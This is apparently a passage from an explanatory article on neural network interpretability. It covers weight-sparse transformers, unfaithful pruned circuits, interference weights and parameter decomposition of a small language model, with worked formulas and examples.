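Part of this advantage comes from measuring size mainly by the number of connections. Suppose a circuit has ten neurons, each of which could read from 20 residual-stream coordinates. In a dense model, the circuit has 200 connections. If each neuron has only four nonzero input weights, the circuit has at most 40, so it is at least five times smaller by this measure even though it still has ten neurons.

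However, sparse weights make the neuron count itself more meaningful. A neuron with four input weights and two output weights can be described briefly by listing all six. Sparse training also discourages redundancy. Replacing a neuron with two copies doubles the number of weights used, and if the total number of nonzero weights is fixed, the extra ones must be taken from elsewhere in the model. Spreading a feature over many neurons uses up extra weights in the same way.

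But even a sparse neuron can have several functions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe single weights. They removed one weight, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and computed

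$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_0}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_0} ,$$

where $L_0$ is the intact model's loss. If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410, and restoring it only on digits brings the loss down to 2.3402, the rule "digits" has a recovery of 0.8. A rule passed if its recovery was at least 0.75 and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 0.25. It also had to apply to at most half of all tokens.

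Fifteen per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed the test on text not used to write the rules, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70M. In a second sparse model, trained on simple stories, 9.6 per cent passed, compared with 1.5 per cent in a dense model with the same architecture. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so weights with more abstract roles would fail.

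One neuron in OpenAI's model responds mainly to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a separate rule for each weight. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. "Detects digits" describes the neuron's activation fairly well, but it leaves out how the neuron distinguishes these cases.

### What sparse models show about ordinary ones

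These results don't show that neurons are good units in ordinary dense models, which aren't trained to use few connections. The sparse training itself made the neurons easier to interpret, much as softmax linear units did. Gao and colleagues also report that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and that scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains hard. Even in the sparse models, some concepts were spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

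The researchers made a first attempt to connect sparse and dense models by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of a dense model. They changed one node that represents the type of quote in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other type of quote. But the bridge maps this single node to a direction that can involve every coordinate of the dense model's residual stream, so the experiment is evidence that the dense model represents the type of quote, not that it has a neuron for it.

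Removing weights from a finished model doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested vision transformers pruned after ordinary training. With 70 and 90 per cent of the weights removed, circuits contained about three and nine times fewer weights than in the dense model, but they used at least as large a share of the remaining weights. Among circuits that reproduced their models equally well, those in four pruned models had slightly more nodes than those in the dense model. So the smaller circuits in OpenAI's models probably come from training under a sparsity constraint, though vision models and models trained on Python code may differ in other ways.

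### Small circuits that differ from the model's mechanism

A pruned circuit can perform a task well and still work differently from the full model. Drori replicated the weight-sparse experiments in February 2026 and found that the circuits can be unfaithful even when they are small and interpretable, according to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026).

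The replication used three tasks and models trained on simple stories. In the first task, the model chooses "he" or "she" to match a name. In the second, it chooses "him" or "her" to match the first of two people, as in "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged her". In the third, it ends a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on the first two tasks. On the third, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

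Drori gave four reasons for doubting the circuits:

- Pruning also succeeded on a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes reached over 95 per cent accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about ten nodes.
- One circuit lacked an important step. In the full model, an attention head looks mainly at the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and this worked only because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive everywhere except on names.
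- Some nodes changed their function. One node had strong negative activations on female names in the pruned circuit, but strong positive activations on male names in the full model.
- Circuits often failed on new prompts. Drori pruned the "him" or "her" task with prompts in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second person. On prompts with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it a probability close to zero.

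Normalisation explains part of the problem. Before the final step, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length. Suppose that 100 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 10, and that the rest of the stream has length 49. The right direction then makes up 0.2 of the whole stream's length of 50. If a circuit keeps only ten of these nodes, they add 1, and if pruning also shrinks the rest of the stream to 4.9, the right direction still makes up 0.2 of the total. The circuit therefore gives the same answer with ten nodes, although the model uses 100. When Drori held the rescaling factors at their values in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to score equally well.

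This criticism applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training itself, and it doesn't prove that OpenAI's own circuits are wrong. Drori replaced ablated activations with zeros because this gave smaller circuits. He later suggested that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes to the pronoun circuit. One of OpenAI's circuits passed a demanding test. It measures the depth of nested lists by averaging a signal over all earlier tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The unpruned model did make these mistakes, as did dense models of similar ability.

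Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not meet a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, which requires that any irrelevant node's activation be replaceable with its value on some other text, not just with its average. They defended using averages by arguing that unnatural activations should harm performance far more often than they help it. This is plausible for a randomly chosen ablation, but pruning searches a huge number of ablations for ones that help, so it can find the exceptions.

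This means the smallest circuit that passes a test can have fewer neurons than the mechanism the model uses. A count from ablation is an upper bound on the fewest neurons that could do the task when the others are fixed, but the model may use many more. Drori expects circuits based on attribution scores, such as those of Arora and colleagues, to have this problem less, because attribution doesn't select nodes directly for good performance. No one seems to have checked this with the same four tests.

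### Interference weights

Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and read its connections from the weights. The direct connection between two units is a virtual weight, the dot product of the vector that one unit writes to the residual stream and the vector that the other uses to read from it. For neuron $i$ in one layer and neuron $j$ in a later one, the virtual weight is $w_j \cdot v_i$.

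Many of these connections serve no purpose. Turner and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Each token has a direct connection to the logit of every token, which makes about 16.8 million virtual weights. The model computes these from only about 2.1 million parameters, so it can't set each one separately, and some end up large by accident. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

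The token "IN", as in the capitalised word "ACETYLCHOLINE", provides an example. Its largest direct connection raises the logit of "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. To separate such weights from useful ones, Turner and colleagues measured two properties. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when one removes the weight, so it is negative for a harmful weight. Effectiveness is the size of the weight's effect on the predictions, whether good or bad:

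$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big] .$$

Here $a$ lists how much the weight adds to each logit, and the variance uses the model's next-token probabilities $p$. If a weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5, the expression in brackets is $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$ and the effectiveness is 0.5. If the token's probability is only 0.001, the effectiveness is about 0.002, so a large weight can have almost no effect. Other parts of the model kept "utions" so improbable that its connection to "IN" was about 1,000 times less effective than that token's most effective connections.

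Across the whole model, large virtual weights were a poor guide to which connections matter. The largest weights were useful for one feature that responds to Chinese text, but for a feature that responds to French word endings, they linked it to Arabic script. Effectiveness was a better guide, since the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, although helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01.

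However, Turner and colleagues could not reduce the model to a few readable connections. After they replaced its MLP neurons with transcoder features, the model had about 331 million virtual weights, and roughly half of a random sample were helpful on average. They estimate that keeping 2.4 per cent of the weights would preserve 90 per cent of the total helpfulness. That is about eight million connections, more than the original model's 2.9 million parameters.

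They used transcoder features because neurons tend to be polysemantic. A single weight between two polysemantic neurons, like those in InceptionV1, stands for many possible relations between features, and it may be useful for one of them and interference for the rest. A researcher who builds a circuit by following the largest weights could therefore include neurons that play no part in the behaviour. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* points out that weight-sparse training avoids this because it guarantees that neurons and residual channels have few connections and no interference weights.

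### Dividing the weights into components

Parameter decomposition doesn't assume that neurons, or any other architectural units, are the right parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} .$$

Each subcomponent reads the input along one direction, $V_c$, and writes the result along another, $U_c$. Splitting an MLP's input matrix into individual neurons is a special case, where $V_c$ contains one neuron's input weights and $U_c$ is 1 for that neuron and 0 for the others. In general, $U_c$ can be nonzero for many neurons, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

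A small example shows how the two counts can differ. Suppose that two neurons read three input features, of which only one is active at a time. The first neuron reads features 1 and 3, and the second reads features 2 and 3:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The three features produce the activations $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, which a later layer can tell apart. One can divide this matrix into two rows, one for each neuron, or into three columns, one for each feature.

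| Active feature | Neurons needed | Column components needed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Any of the three | 2 | 3 |

The neuron count is too high for feature 3 and too low for the three features together. If all three are equally common, an input uses 1.33 neurons on average but only one column component. A method that uses as few parts as possible for each input would therefore choose the columns.

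Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to predict which subcomponents each token needs. The training rewards decompositions that need few subcomponents and still reproduce the model's output when any combination of the others is removed. Removing all the others together would be too weak a test, because their effects can cancel. If one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both seem unnecessary, even though removing either one alone changes it by 5. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method tries random ones and also searches for the most damaging ones.

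The same idea has come up in reply to criticism of pruned circuits. A circuit that must work under many different ablations of the remaining nodes can no longer rely on one convenient set of ablations.

Requiring each input to use few subcomponents doesn't determine how many subcomponents there are. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy model in which layers of 21 neurons contain 64 circuits, only one of which is active on any input. Groups of eight circuits share the same neurons so that the sum of each group is also a single subcomponent. Eight combined subcomponents and 64 separate ones then do equally well, since each input needs only one either way. To favour the separate ones, the method adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency of use. The penalty for a subcomponent that is fully active on $f$ tokens in a batch is $f\log_2(1+f)$. If each of eight circuits is active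 once, the penalty is $8\log_2 9 \approx 25$ for a combined subcomponent and 8 in total for eight separate ones. Whether a layer has eight or 64 components therefore depends on this penalty.

### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and 3,072 neurons in each MLP. The decomposition used 9,972 subcomponents, and processing a token required 205 of them on average. These subcomponent counts aren't directly comparable to the model's 12,288 MLP neurons, because they include the attention layers and cover each MLP's two matrices separately.

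Keeping only the subcomponents that each token needs raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model reached that loss after about 12 per cent of its training, so the decomposition misses a good deal of what the model learned later. The decomposition is also only partly robust to removing damaging combinations of subcomponents. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.8, but after 160 steps it was 25. For comparison, setting all the decomposed weights to zero gives about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness would be desirable, but these figures are a reason not to treat the subcomponents as the model's true parts yet.

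They also compared the method with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. The parameter decomposition lost less performance for a given number of active parts, under all three ways of counting those parts. This clear advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on the same objectives, although the transcoders did worse on objectives they hadn't been trained on. The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features and split less as the dictionary grew.

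In attention layers, single subcomponents typically spanned several heads, so the parts that the method finds don't always match architectural boundaries. Bushnaq and colleagues also traced circuits for choosing possessive pronouns and closing brackets, and edited the model's weights by hand, which changed how it predicts emoticons. A successful edit is good evidence that the chosen subcomponents affect the behaviour, but it doesn't show that there is only one way to divide the weights.

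Some decompositions contained subcomponents that took part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along $V_c$ and the other when it pointed the opposite way. Gated neurons have the same ambiguity when their positive and negative activations have different meanings. Anyone who counts subcomponents instead of neurons therefore still needs to check whether each one has a single function.
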